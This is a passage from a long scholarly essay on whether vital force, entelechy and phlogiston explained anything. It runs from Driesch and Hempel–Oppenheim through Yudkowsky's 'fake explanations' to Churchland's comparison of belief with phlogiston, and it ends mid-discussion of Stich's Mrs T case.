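In 1894 Driesch was still a mechanist. He proposed that cells influence one another chemically, and that each cell's fate depends on the signals it receives at its position, which he assumed was set relative to the poles of the egg. The following year he cut sea urchin embryos in half after they had formed an inner and an outer layer. Each half had lost one of the poles, but it healed and grew a gut whose three sections had the right proportions. Driesch could not see how his theory would allow for this, and in 1899 he gave up looking for a mechanism.

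His argument for a vital agent came later, in lectures of 1907 and 1908. He wrote the fate of a cell, X, as a function of three things:

X = f(l, s, E)

Here l is the cell's position, s is the size of the whole embryo, and E is whatever makes the result a properly proportioned animal. Any fragment of a suitable size can form the whole, so if E were a machine, each fragment would have to contain the complete machine. The fragments also overlap, so each cell would have to serve as a different part of many different machines. Driesch thought that no machine could be like this, and that no machine keeps working after it is cut up. He concluded that E is an entelechy, a name he took from Aristotle. By this he meant an agent without a location in space that uses the matter of the egg to produce the finished form.

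Driesch defined entelechy more carefully than earlier vitalists had defined vital force. He held that it adds no energy, so Rubner's calorimeter could not detect it. In his account, it suspends chemical reactions and lets them proceed at the right moment. He compared it to the demon imagined by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, which sorts fast molecules from slow ones. *Entelechy and Energy* (2024) links his idea to the physics of Wilhelm Ostwald and Georg Helm, who wanted to base all of physical science on energy.

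But the zoologist Herbert Jennings pointed out that if entelechies intervene, two physically identical embryos in identical surroundings might develop differently, and no experimenter could ever find out why. Ariew and da Silva, in *Vitalism* (2022), report that the philosopher Arthur Lovejoy thought Jennings had misread Driesch. Jennings then published a letter from Driesch, who agreed that complete physical knowledge of a living system does not completely characterise it.

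### What embryologists did with his problem

The weak point in Driesch's argument is the premise that nothing can be cut up and remain complete. His experiments separated whole cells or groups of cells, and every cell has a full set of DNA. Holstein therefore thinks modern biology can explain Driesch's paradox, since DNA is the preformed material structure that he considered unthinkable. But DNA only partly explains it, because if all the cells have the same DNA, something still has to determine which part each cell forms.

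Several embryologists took up that question. In 1924 Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold moved a small piece of tissue from one newt embryo to another, where it caused the surrounding cells to help form a second body axis. Spemann acknowledged that Driesch had set the problem, but he looked for the answer in a signal that spreads through tissue. The American zoologist Charles Child looked to differences in metabolic rate along the body.

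In 1969 Lewis Wolpert reduced the problem to a French flag. A row of identical cells has to become one-third blue, one-third white and one-third red, however many cells there are. Suppose that a chemical is kept at a concentration c₀ at one end of a row of length L and at zero at the other, so that it falls evenly between them:

c(x) = c₀(1 − x/L)

Each cell turns blue if the concentration is above two-thirds of c₀, red if it is below one-third, and white otherwise. The boundaries then fall at L/3 and 2L/3. If someone cuts the row in half and the piece restores the high level at one end and zero at the other, the boundaries move to one-third and two-thirds of the new length, so the smaller flag has the right proportions. No cell needs a plan of the flag, and nothing outside the cells has to oversee them.

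Real embryos are messier, but biologists have found gradients that work this way. In the fruit fly, a protein called Bicoid is most concentrated at the head end and switches on different genes at different levels. Wolpert once thought that Driesch's E was the genetic programme inside each cell. Bolduc notes that some theorists now find talk of a genetic "program" as animistic as entelechy. The complaint about the word is fair, but scientists can measure Bicoid, change how much of it an egg contains, and see the body parts shift.

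Later experiments also showed that Driesch had overstated the facts. In the 1930s the Swedish biologist Sven Hörstadius cut eight-cell sea urchin embryos in half across the axis from pole to pole, and the upper half formed a hollow ball with no gut. The egg's first two divisions run along this axis, so each of the first four cells receives some material from both ends, which is why Driesch's separated cells could make whole larvae. Roux's result with frogs also had a simple explanation. In 1910 J. F. McClendon removed one cell of a two-cell frog embryo, where Roux had left it dead in place, and the remaining cell formed a whole embryo.

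Bolduc partly defends Driesch. Vitalism played no part in Driesch's refutation of Roux, because he was still a mechanist when he did those experiments, and entelechy never led anyone to a new fact. Driesch admitted in 1913 that vitalism had nothing to do with the progress of zoology in the narrower sense. But he defined the problem more sharply in order to prove vitalism, and embryologists worked on his version of it for most of a century. His case is unusual in that the failed explanation left behind a better description of what it was meant to explain.

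### Broad and Crick

In 1925 the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad argued that even if Driesch had shown that no machine could do what an embryo does, it would not follow that an entelechy was at work. Broad distinguished substantial vitalism, which holds that living things contain an extra component found in nothing else, from emergent vitalism, which holds that they consist only of ordinary matter. According to emergent vitalism, matter arranged as it is in living things behaves in ways nobody could deduce, even in principle, from how its parts behave elsewhere. Broad rejected substantial vitalism because nobody had ever isolated an entelechy or had any independent evidence of one. He took emergent vitalism seriously and thought chemistry offered plain examples of such behavior. He held that even complete knowledge of silver and of chlorine would not allow anyone to predict the properties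 of silver chloride.

Physicists soon undermined that example. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to explain why two hydrogen atoms bond, and chemists went on to calculate the properties of many compounds from the laws that govern their electrons and nuclei. Broad's distinction still holds, since someone can think that a living body has properties its molecules lack without believing in a vital force. Du Bois-Reymond's argument about the iron particle does not count against that view.

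Many biologists of the 1920s and 1930s, including Joseph Needham and Ludwig von Bertalanffy, accepted a view of this kind, called organicism. They held that one cannot understand the parts of an organism in isolation from the whole, but they posited no additional force. Ariew and da Silva treat organicism as a third option beside mechanism and vitalism. Bognon-Küss, Chen and Wolfe (2018), in *Metaphysics, Function and the Engineering of Life*, describe it as a lighter version of vitalism, without the extra metaphysics. Either description fits, and the disagreement shows how little of the old doctrine remained.

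By 1966 biologists also had a physical account of heredity. James Watson and Francis Crick had worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, and Jacques Monod and François Jacob had proposed in 1961 how cells with the same genes could differ. Researchers had just finished working out the genetic code, which relates DNA to protein. In a short book published in 1966, Crick wrote that the aim of modern biology was to explain all of biology by physics and chemistry, and told any remaining vitalists that what they believed "only cranks will believe tomorrow".

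Crick was announcing a result that others had reached piecemeal over 120 years, without anyone needing to disprove vital force in general. The embryologist C. H. Waddington, unimpressed, asked whether physics included the quark, then a new and strange proposal, and whether biologists would count as vitalists if they needed something equally odd. This is a good question because physics has added forces and particles before. The answer depends on whether the new entity comes with laws that experimenters can use to predict results.

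### Did biology ever refute vitalism?

Chen (2019), in *Revisiting the Logical Empiricist Criticisms of Vitalism*, thinks the usual reason for rejecting Driesch is bad. Biologists and philosophers now tend to say that entelechies don't exist because everything is physical and entelechies are not. Chen points out that this assumes what the vitalist denies. The philosophers who criticised Driesch in the 1930s objected that he had no laws of entelechy, which had nothing to do with whether entelechy was material. *A Historico-Logical Re-assessment of Hans Driesch's Vitalism* (Chen, 2022) accordingly calls Driesch's doctrine "an unestablished theory rather than a metaphysical heresy". Chen also thinks the doctrine's failure shows how little we still understand about life itself, as opposed to heredity, metabolism and other things living bodies do.

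Marco Masi goes further in *Vitalism and cognition in a conscious universe* (2022), arguing that biology has ignored vitalism rather than falsified it, though he stops short of endorsing it. He grants that particular versions have failed, such as the theory that illness is an imbalance of humours. But he thinks nobody has disproved the underlying intuitions that physics and chemistry alone cannot account for the origin of life, the growth of form, the variety of species or the striving of living things. He says that genes do not contain a blueprint of the body, that salamanders regrow lost limbs, and that no laboratory has built a living cell from scratch. He also suggests that sleep might recharge a vital energy, since no food can replace sleep. His paper repeats the legend that Wöhler's synthesis of urea refuted Berzelius.

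He is right that no experiment rules out every possible vital principle. The best reply begins with Philipp Frank, one of the critics Chen discusses. Frank admitted that he could not force anyone to give up entelechy, just as he could not force anyone to regard heat as the motion of particles. But he held that gaps in the mechanical account cannot justify entelechy, and that a vitalist has to say what it does. Masi's version gives no rule for how much vital energy a night's sleep restores or which limbs a vital principle can regrow.

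Masi's evidence also counts against vital force. To show that genes are not enough, he cites chemical signals between cells, electrical voltages across their membranes and networks of interacting proteins, all physical processes that biologists found by looking for mechanisms. Driesch thought no mechanism could explain his half-larvae, but within a century embryologists had measured the gradients that signal a cell's position. Whenever vital force was given a definite role, as a source of heat, an agent of fermentation or an organiser of embryos, researchers found something else that filled it. Masi keeps vital force only where he gives it no definite role. Bechtel and Richardson similarly conclude that better mechanistic explanations overtook vitalism. They deny that it was unscientific, since Pasteur and Driesch were excellent experimenters who tested their views and often saw real faults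 in the mechanisms of their day.

### The word "life"

Biologists dropped "vital force" and kept "life", although they have never agreed on a definition of it. NASA adopted one that describes life as a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution. Biologists disagree about whether viruses, which evolve but have no metabolism of their own, are alive. A sterile animal is certainly alive, although it cannot reproduce. Masi infers that something in life escapes physical description. The molecular biologist Andrew Ellington concludes the opposite, that there is no such thing as life, only replicators of varying complexity, and that the word belongs to poets.

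The lack of an agreed definition of life does not imply that living things contain a special substance or that life does not exist, just as disagreement about where a hill becomes a mountain implies neither of these things about mountains. Biologists can describe in detail what a yeast cell does that a grain of sand does not. Cases such as viruses are hard to classify because they do only some of these things.

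## The charge that phlogiston and vital force explained nothing, from 1948

Biologists gave up vital force as they found other causes for what it was supposed to explain. Some writers judge it more harshly and think that neither vital force nor phlogiston ever explained anything. On this view, a chemist who said that wood burns because it contains phlogiston was only naming whatever makes wood burn. This is different from calling the theory false. Stahl was wrong to think that tin loses something when it turns to ash, but he could be wrong only because he had made a definite claim, and these writers deny that the claim was definite.

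### Entelechy without laws

Hempel and Oppenheim brought this charge against Driesch's entelechy in 1948, in the article that introduced the terms "explanandum" and "explanans". They held that an explanation must contain general laws, that those laws must be needed to derive what is being explained, and that observation or experiment must be able to test the whole. In their view, entelechy met none of these conditions. They accepted that an explanation can refer to things nobody can see, such as gravitational fields, because physicists can test claims about these fields indirectly and have laws for their strength and for the motion of bodies in them. Driesch had no such laws for entelechy. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that "explanatory power never resides in a concept, but always in the general laws" that use it.

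Hempel and Oppenheim also suggested that entelechy seemed to explain something because people know from their own lives what it is to act for a purpose, which makes an embryo that develops as if it had a goal seem less strange. They thought this feeling was a poor guide, since relativity explains a great deal and strikes most people as bizarre, while many familiar-sounding explanations are only metaphors. They borrowed an example from the philosopher Edgar Zilsel. If a town has been bombed for months, we can easily understand why its people have lost heart, and just as easily why they have become defiant. This understanding would not have helped anyone predict which would happen.

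Their complaint about testing is weaker than their complaint about laws. Claims about entelechy were at least partly testable. Driesch claimed that no mechanism could build a complete animal from part of an embryo, and embryologists found mechanisms that can. The lack of laws was more serious. Driesch's formula made a cell's fate depend on its position, the size of the embryo and entelechy. An experimenter could measure the first two, but could only find out what entelechy had done by looking at the finished larva.

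### Yudkowsky's fake explanations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on reasoning and artificial intelligence, extended the charge to phlogiston in a series of blog essays. In *Fake Causality* (2007), he argued that chemists never used phlogiston to predict the outcome of a reaction. They watched a flame go out in a closed container and then said the air must be saturated with phlogiston. He thought they could have explained any other result just as well.

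Some simple arithmetic shows why this would be a fault. Suppose that a metal heated in air can gain weight, lose weight or stay the same. A theory that fits all three results equally well gives each of them a probability of 1/3. A theory on which metals always gain weight gives that result a probability of 1. Each time a metal gains weight, the odds therefore shift by a factor of three:

P(gain | definite theory) ÷ P(gain | empty theory) = 1 ÷ 1/3 = 3

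Guyton found that seven metals gained weight. If these count as independent trials, they favour the definite theory over the empty one by 3⁷, or 2,187 to 1. A single metal that lost weight would have refuted the definite theory and not the empty one, but only because the empty theory was compatible with any result.

Yudkowsky thinks people miss this because they count the same evidence twice. If we infer from a wet pavement that it has rained, we cannot then count the wet pavement as a prediction that confirms the rain. Chemists who inferred phlogiston from the heat and light of a fire could come to feel that phlogiston had predicted both. He warns that "fake explanations don't feel fake", and recommends predicting things one does not already know.

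*Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, published on 25 August 2007, applies the same criticism to vital force. Yudkowsky compares it to the doctor in Molière's comedy who explains that a drug puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive potency". Someone who believes that a vital force moves the hand cannot tell from this whether the hand will give off heat or absorb it. He gives four signs of a mysterious answer:

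- People who accept it stop asking questions, although it gives them no idea what to expect.
- It consists of a substance or force with no internal workings.
- Its supporters take pride in how far the phenomenon lies beyond ordinary science.
- The phenomenon remains as puzzling as before.

His example of pride is the physicist Lord Kelvin, who wrote that living things affect matter in a way "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". Readers pointed out that "hitherto entered on" leaves room for later inquiry.

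Readers also noticed that the essay calls Wöhler's synthesis of urea a major blow to vitalism, although no evidence can count against an idea that fits every observation. Yudkowsky granted the point, but replied that a mysterious answer does rule out one thing, the discovery of a non-mysterious explanation. This describes Driesch well, because he argued that there was no mechanism to find, but it is a poor description of the vitalists who thought that living bodies produced extra heat, since Rubner could test their claim with a calorimeter.

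In *Dissolving the Question* (2008), Yudkowsky turned from bad answers to bad questions. Two people can disagree about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it, even though they expect the same observations. Proving that their dispute is pointless does not explain why they are having it. Yudkowsky wants a step-by-step account of how the mind produces the feeling that something is still unanswered, and he thinks a complete account would make the feeling go away. Explaining why the confusion was useful to our ancestors would not be enough, because that leaves out how it arises. His main example is free will.

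Chemists asked where phlogiston goes when wood burns, which was a reasonable question because a large log leaves only a small heap of ash. The burning wood reacts with oxygen from the air and leaves mostly as carbon dioxide and water vapour, which explains why phlogiston seemed to escape. Chemists could discover this without studying the mind, whereas Yudkowsky's method is meant for questions that still seem open when all such facts are known.

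### What phlogiston ruled out

Yudkowsky is unfair to Stahl, whose theory did give chemists definite expectations. Stahl listed the materials that contain phlogiston, so a smelter could expect tallow, but not sand, to turn the ash of tin back into tin. He could also check whether a material contained phlogiston in two separate ways, by burning it and by heating it with a metal's ash. If a candle goes out in a closed vessel because the air is saturated with phlogiston, a second candle lowered into that air should go out at once. A plant should make the air fit for burning again, since Stahl thought that plants remove phlogiston from the atmosphere. In 1771 Priestley put a sprig of mint into air in which a candle had burned out, and ten days later another candle burned in it perfectly well. He was not testing Stahl's theory, but the result was what it would lead one to expect.

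Some consequences of phlogiston theory were false, since the calx of mercury returns to metal without charcoal. But Priestley's 1783 experiment with lead supported the theory. If it had fitted every possible result, neither finding could have counted for or against it.

*Lost in Innovation* (2023) quotes the American chemist Gilbert Lewis, who wrote in 1926 that the phlogiston chemists had been essentially right in how they classified reactions. They had grouped burning with the calcination of metals, as chemists still do.

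The charge of emptiness does fit some things that Stahl and his followers attributed to phlogiston. Blumenthal and Ladyman point out that Stahl's theory had several causes of evaporation and expansion. Phlogiston could make a body volatile, but so could water, and the mercurial earth was elastic as well, so he could account for almost any case after the fact. Juncker said that a body's colour depends on how much phlogiston it contains, but he could measure the phlogiston in a red or yellow body only by its colour.

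By the 1780s, when Lavoisier called phlogiston a Proteus, this looseness had spread to the core of the theory. Blumenthal and Ladyman find that new versions multiplied quickly, especially from 1784. Individual versions could still be quite definite. Kirwan's was definite enough to fail a test, and Cavendish's had at least as much content as Lavoisier's theory, though it included an extra ingredient that added nothing to its explanations. But by then, a chemist who said only that a reaction involved phlogiston, without specifying a version, told his readers very little.

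Lavoisier faced a similar charge. Boantza and Gal quote James St John, who accepted the oxygen theory but wrote in 1788 that Lavoisier's matter of heat was still phlogiston, "whether we call it phlogiston, caloric, or in plain English, fire". St John was right that Lavoisier continued to treat heat as a substance. Although caloric does not exist, the idea was not empty, because Lavoisier could measure caloric by the weight of ice it melted and compare one reaction with another.

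### Liebig's urea and Driesch's larvae

Liebig's vital force is harder to judge. He held that it had a strength and opposed the chemical attraction in food, but he had no separate measurement of that strength. His only evidence that the force had been greater than the attraction was that the food had been digested.

He was more definite about muscles. He thought a muscle uses up vital force when it works and its tissue then breaks down, so the nitrogen in a person's urine should show how much work the muscles have done. In 1865 two scientists in Zurich, Adolf Fick and Johannes Wislicenus, tested this by climbing the Faulhorn, a Swiss mountain, on a diet of starch, fat and sugar. Lifting Fick's 66 kilograms up the 1,956 metres he climbed takes about 300 kilocalories. The nitrogen in his urine showed he had broken down about 37 grams of protein, which by modern figures would supply only about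 150 kilocalories. His muscles must have got most of their energy from something else.

Liebig's account of muscle was a real scientific theory, though it was wrong. The vital force added little to it, because the theory's prediction linked muscular work to urine, and a chemist could have made that prediction without mentioning any special force.

Driesch's entelechy did not produce even a prediction of this kind. A follower of Driesch could have said, consistently with the doctrine, that entelechy lacked the right materials in those of Hörstadius's half-embryos that grew no gut. But he could not have used the doctrine to predict which halves would fail.

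### Gravity and genes

Newton and the early geneticists also used terms for things they could not describe. Newton published his law of gravitation in 1687 without knowing what makes bodies attract each other, and Leibniz accused him of bringing back the occult qualities of medieval philosophy, powers that people had named but not explained. But the law had consequences that anyone could calculate. It makes gravity weaken with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre. The Moon is about 60 times as far from that centre as we are, so it should fall towards the Earth 60², or 3,600, times more slowly than a dropped stone:

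9.8 m/s² ÷ 3,600 = 0.0027 m/s²

The Moon's orbit gives an independent figure, because a body moving in a circle is always accelerating towards the centre. With an orbital radius r of 384,000 kilometres and a period T of 27.3 days:

4π²r ÷ T² = 0.0027 m/s²

Newton made this comparison in the units of his day. He still didn't know what gravity was, but he had shown that whatever pulls down a stone also holds the Moon in its orbit.

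The gene had a similar start. The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word in 1909 and deliberately did not say what a gene is made of. Gregor Mendel had already worked out rules of inheritance from pea plants. Under these rules, each plant carries two factors for seed shape and passes on one at random, and a seed is wrinkled only if it gets the wrinkled factor from both parents. Crossing plants that carry one factor of each kind should therefore give wrinkled seeds a quarter of the time (½ × ½). Mendel counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1.

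In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant proposed that genes sit in a line on a chromosome, and that the farther apart two genes are, the more often a fruit fly passes on one without the other. He found that this happened 29.7 per cent of the time for the genes for white eyes and vermilion eyes, and 3.0 per cent for vermilion eyes and miniature wings. If the three genes lie on a line, the figure for white eyes and miniature wings should be close to the sum, 32.7, or the difference, 26.7. It was 33.7. Sturtevant's teacher, Thomas Hunt Morgan, said as late as 1934 that geneticists did not agree on whether genes were physical things or fictions, and that it made no difference to their experiments. Hempel and Oppenheim listed the gene theory in 1948 as a model of explanation by hidden structure, five years before Watson and Crick described the structure of DNA.

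Not knowing the mechanism was therefore no obstacle to explanation. Newton and Sturtevant had laws that yielded numbers, and they could check a number from one kind of observation against a number from another. Stahl had no numbers for phlogiston, but he could at least test what he expected of a material in the furnace by burning it. Barthez took Newton as his model but copied only his reluctance to speculate about causes.

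### Telling at the time

Newton drew the distinction in later editions of his *Opticks*. He wrote that crediting each kind of thing with its own occult quality tells us nothing, but that deriving a few general principles from the phenomena, and then showing how other things follow from them, is a great step even if nobody knows the principles' causes. Contemporaries could apply this test without knowing whether a concept would later be replaced, and several did, including Barthez's own followers, Lavoisier in 1785, and Jennings while Driesch was still alive.

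Nobody could tell at the time whether a term would later acquire laws. Chen describes how philosophers from the 1930s on contrasted the entelechy with the atom. Mach had warned that "atom" would be an empty word for anyone who could not connect it with a body of observations. Philipp Frank answered that Mach had underestimated the mathematics, which by then tied atoms closely to measurement. Ernest Nagel added that the atoms of Democritus, John Dalton and modern physics were quite different things. Democritus was only speculating when he proposed atoms, and a critic in ancient Greece could fairly have said so without being able to foresee Dalton.

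In *Monthly Blog 77, Ideas Taking a Wrong Turn*, Corfield calls phlogiston a wrong turning and suggests that dark matter may be another "filler" for a gap in knowledge. She notes that researchers later confirm some fillers and discard others. But astronomers estimated the amount of dark matter from the speeds of stars in galaxies, and could check that estimate against how strongly galaxies bend light. Dark matter could still turn out not to exist, as caloric did, but the hypothesis would have been testable even though it was false.

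People can recognise an empty theory at the time by asking what it lets them predict. If Yudkowsky is right about how fake explanations feel, the theory's supporters are badly placed to do this, and critics usually have to do it for them. Recognising a false theory often takes longer, because someone has to find the evidence. Chemists took most of a century to discover that Stahl's phlogiston was mainly false, while Jennings could see within a few years that Driesch's entelechy was mainly empty.

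## Phlogiston as a model for discarding belief and desire, 1956 to 1990

Before philosophers could compare belief with phlogiston, they had to see "belief" as a term in a theory, since a theory can turn out to be false. They took this idea from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who did not want to discard the word. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars imagined ancestors who could talk about public objects, behaviour and what one another's remarks meant, but had no words for thoughts. A genius among them, Jones, wanted to explain why people act intelligently even when they are not thinking out loud. He proposed that inner episodes, modelled on speech, cause this behaviour. On this theory, if a hungry man says "Here is something to eat" and eats it, the true cause of his eating, given his hunger, is an inner utterance of the same sentence.

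Jones modelled inner speech on only some features of spoken language, mainly that it is about things and can be true or false. He did not suppose that inner speech involves a hidden tongue or makes any sound, much as physicists compare gas molecules to tiny balls without supposing that molecules have a colour. Sellars thought this framework was broadly correct, but he was more cautious than the philosophers who took up his idea. He wrote that it would be "paradoxical and, indeed, incorrect" to call the concepts of thoughts theoretical, although the difference between theory and observation helps to explain them.

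### From sensations to "eliminative materialism"

In 1960 W. V. Quine wrote of mental states and the bodily states that accompany them, "The bodily states exist anyway; why add the others?" He saw no real difference between rejecting pain on these grounds and finding out what it is. According to Tümkaya, Quine was extending a point about mathematics. When mathematicians define one notion in terms of another, we can say either that they have explained the old notion or made it redundant.

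Paul Feyerabend argued in 1963 that people ordinarily think of the mind as non-physical, so if everything is physical, mental processes as they conceive them do not exist. Critics replied that this was meaningless because our ordinary language about the mind rules it out. Feyerabend answered that they were protecting ordinary language from all possible evidence. A chemist could have protected phlogiston in the same way, by defining an inflammable body as one that contains it.

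Rorty's comparison of sensations with demons was part of this defence. He applied it to sensations but not to thoughts. Some objected that a sensation, by definition, could not be a brain process. He replied that discoveries change how people use words.

James Cornman, an opponent, coined the name "eliminative materialism" in 1968. He objected that nobody posits sensations to explain something else, because we experience them directly. This is a strong objection to the comparison with phlogiston, which Stahl inferred from burning. Paul and Patricia Churchland, who became the position's best-known defenders, preferred to call it revisionary materialism, because nobody can say in advance how much of our everyday view of the mind will survive.

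### Churchland's argument

By 1981 Paul Churchland thought that sensations no longer posed much of a problem for materialists, and that their opponents had fallen back on beliefs and desires. Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude to a proposition, something that can be true or false. One can believe, hope or fear that it will rain. Churchland called the everyday way of explaining people by such states folk psychology. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* he compared its rules with a law of physics:

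if x has mass m and a net force f acts on x, then x accelerates at f/m

if x fears that p, then x desires that not-p

if x believes that p, and believes that if p then q, then (barring confusion or distraction) x believes that q

The physical law relies on relations between numbers, and the rules about people rely on relations between propositions. Otherwise Churchland saw no difference, and he was surprised that philosophers had taken so long to notice that folk psychology is a theory. His argument against it has five premises:

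1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory of what causes behaviour, so it could be false.
2. It leaves a great deal of mental life unexplained.
3. Neither its content nor its success has noticeably improved in more than two thousand years.
4. Its categories show no sign of fitting in with physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience, which promise to explain human behaviour.
5. A theory with these faults is a serious candidate for outright elimination.

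He concluded that folk psychology is such a candidate, and said that the evidence so far supported nothing stronger.

Many critics reject the first premise. We use "I believe" and "I want" to warn, promise and congratulate as well as to explain. Bogdan (2015) describes everyday psychology as a social practice of gathering and sharing information about one another that assumes no view of how the mind works inside. Other philosophers think we predict people by simulation, feeding pretend beliefs and desires into our own decision-making to see what we would do, which requires no theory of the mind. In *What is folk psychology?*, Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) added that the phrase is ambiguous. It can mean a body of information in people's heads that they use to make predictions, or a theory implicit in what they say about minds, and an argument against one need not work against the other.

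Ramsey replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that eliminativists don't need a theory, only a concept that sets requirements and a world in which nothing meets them. The concept of a cherub, for example, belongs to no theory, and there are no cherubs. This is correct, but it loses much of the comparison with phlogiston. Chemists dropped phlogiston because oxygen explained what phlogiston had been used to explain. If belief was never mainly an explanation, a better explanation of behaviour would not replace it in the same way.

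To support the second premise, Churchland listed mental illness, creative imagination, differences in intelligence, sleep, memory and the ability to catch a fly ball on the run as things folk psychology does not explain. Terence Horgan and James Woodward objected in 1985 that a theory can be incomplete without being false. Churchland had already admitted this, but his example of learning is harder to dismiss. Folk psychology treats learning as acquiring and storing beliefs, yet infants and animals learn without language, and infants have to learn how to form and handle beliefs.

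The scope of folk psychology has also shrunk. People once explained the wind by its anger and the moon by its jealousy, and over the last two or three thousand years they have gradually restricted such explanations to human beings and the higher animals. Churchland wrote that even there we are hardly better at explaining behaviour than Sophocles was. He called folk psychology a degenerating research programme, using Lakatos's term. Musgrave had judged phlogiston by the same standard, but the two cases look quite different, because phlogiston theory ended with too many conflicting versions and folk psychology has hardly changed. Defenders of folk psychology add that it has led to plenty of fruitful research in scientific psychology.

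Churchland said that folk psychology's lack of fit with the other sciences reminded him of how vitalism must have looked as organic chemistry advanced. The comparison is loose, because Liebig, who did as much as anyone to advance organic chemistry, believed in vital force throughout. A lack of fit may also mean less than Churchland supposed. According to *What Price Neurophilosophy?*, for example, biologists never managed to reduce classical genetics, the study of inheritance by breeding experiments, to molecular genetics, yet they did not eliminate it.

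The most common reply to Churchland is that folk psychology works. Two friends who agree to meet at a station at three on Thursday can each predict, days ahead, where the other will be. No neuroscientist could do this from a brain scan. Jerry Fodor, among others, concluded that the best explanation of this success is that people really do have beliefs and desires. Eliminativists answer that false theories can also succeed, and that people tend to overlook a theory's failures when they have no alternative. Stahl was right that tallow would restore tin from its ash, but modern chemists can explain that success without phlogiston. Eliminativists need a similar explanation of why attributing beliefs to people works so well, and they do not yet have one.

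### How a definition could have saved phlogiston

Many philosophers in 1981 thought that functionalism protected the concept of belief from being replaced by neuroscience. A functionalist defines a mental state by what causes it and what it causes. Pain, for instance, is the state that injury produces and that makes a creature wince and want the state to stop. Creatures with very different brains could be in this state, as could a machine. So a description of one kind of brain could not replace the word "pain", because it would leave out what they all have in common.

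Churchland replied with a story about alchemy. Some alchemists held that four spirits, called mercury, sulphur, yellow arsenic and sal ammoniac, give substances their properties. Mercury made metals shiny and easy to melt. Churchland imagined an alchemist defending this theory against Lavoisier's chemistry. The alchemist says that "ensouled by mercury" had only ever meant that a substance tends to reflect light, to melt when heated and to combine with other substances in the same state, not that a spirit was present. He concludes that atomic chemistry cannot replace alchemy, because many materials could be in this condition, whatever their atoms were like.

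Churchland thought the same recipe would produce a "cracking good defense" of phlogiston. A defender could define "highly phlogisticated" by how a body behaves, point to the variety of materials that burn or turn to calx, declare the state irreducible, and promise to deal with the remaining defects later. The same method could rescue the four humours of medieval medicine and the vital essence. So being able to define belief by its causes and effects is no evidence that people have beliefs. If our ancestors had credited us with a quite different set of inner states, we could have defined those just as easily.

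This is a convincing reply to people who think that a functional definition settles the matter. It is less convincing as a parallel, because a functional definition of phlogiston gives up more than a functional definition of belief does. "Highly phlogisticated", on the new definition, means little more than "combustible", a word that chemists still use. The definition keeps what Stahl wanted to explain and drops the material that was supposed to explain it. People who talk about beliefs have never had a comparable opinion about what beliefs consist of, so a functional definition gives up very little of what they meant.

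Churchland also responded to the objection that folk psychology describes an ideal of rational thought, so human lapses cannot refute it. He pointed out that its rules cover much that nobody admires, such as the rule that a person who wants something with all his heart and learns that he cannot have it is usually shattered. Although we value some of the patterns, the whole description could be false.

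Another difficulty is that phlogiston was an expert's term and never became part of everyone's common sense. Churchland seems to have noticed this, because he supposed in his story that the four spirits had done so. Chemists dropped phlogiston within a generation, and people went on lighting fires as before. Belief and desire, by contrast, are involved in every trial, quarrel and promise. Fodor thought that their collapse would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species".

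Common sense has been wrong before, however. Churchland mentioned the old belief that the heavens turn around us every day. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, used phlogiston and caloric as examples from science, and witches as the standard example from folk belief. The turning heavens are the better precedent for discarding the concept of belief, because all kinds of people accepted them and thought they could see them. Astronomers had to explain why the sky appears to turn, and they did. The objection therefore shows that phlogiston is a poor guide to how ordinary people would give up a concept, but not that ordinary concepts are safe from being discarded.

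### Whether anyone can deny belief without contradiction

Churchland knew that most readers could not imagine life without beliefs, so he ended his paper with three possible futures. In the first, neuroscientists describe the state of a brain as a shape in four or five dimensions, and a sentence that a person accepts is only a projection of that shape into fewer dimensions. In the second, people learn an artificial language whose sentences are neither true nor false, and which reflects the brain's workings better than English does. In the third, implants link people's brains directly. The bundle of nerves that joins the two halves of a human brain has about 200 million fibres. If each fibre carried only one bit per second, the bundle would carry 200 million bits per second, compared with fewer than 500 for spoken English. Since the two halves of a brain learn to work together, Churchland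 saw no reason why two people with linked brains could not.

These stories do not answer the objection that the position refutes itself. C. D. Broad made a version of this objection in 1925, arguing that people who wrongly think they have minds are at least making a misjudgement, which is itself a mental state. In the version Churchland discussed, critics said that a string of sounds is a statement only if it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate. On that view, if there are no beliefs, the sentence "there are no beliefs" is meaningless and so cannot be true.

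Churchland replied that this argument assumes the theory of meaning that eliminativists reject. He illustrated this with a parody he credited to Patricia Churchland, set in a time when everyone takes for granted that vital spirit is what makes a body alive. When someone denies that vital spirit exists, his opponents answer that if he is right, he has no vital spirit and must be dead, so his noises mean nothing. Their answer fails because the man is alive for some other reason. Likewise, the eliminativist's statement may be meaningful for some reason that does not involve belief.

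The parody defeats the simple version of the charge. But biologists did eventually find out what keeps a speaker alive, whereas eliminativists have no agreed account of what makes a statement meaningful without belief. Paul Boghossian pressed this point in 1990, arguing that if thoughts have no content, then sentences have none either, and it is hard to see how an eliminativist could then call folk psychology false. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey answered that an eliminativist could look for a theory of language that does without truth conditions, the circumstances in which a sentence would be true. They granted that the size of this task makes eliminativism implausible, but not incoherent. That seems right, since the opponents of vital spirit also waited a long time for their alternative.

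### Stich and the case of Mrs T

Stephen Stich's *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983) made a more specific objection to the everyday practice of sorting beliefs by their content, that is, by what they are about. It argued that content is too vague for a science and that sorting by it fails for people very unlike us, such as small children and the mentally ill.

Stich's best-known example was an elderly woman he called Mrs T, who had lived through the assassination of President McKinley in 1901. As she lost her memory, she continued to say that McKinley was assassinated, but could no longer say whether he was dead or what an assassination was. It is unclear in folk psychology whether she still believed that McKinley was assassinated. Stich proposed that psychologists should sort mental states by their form and interactions, without regard to what they mean, as a computer handles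 symbols.

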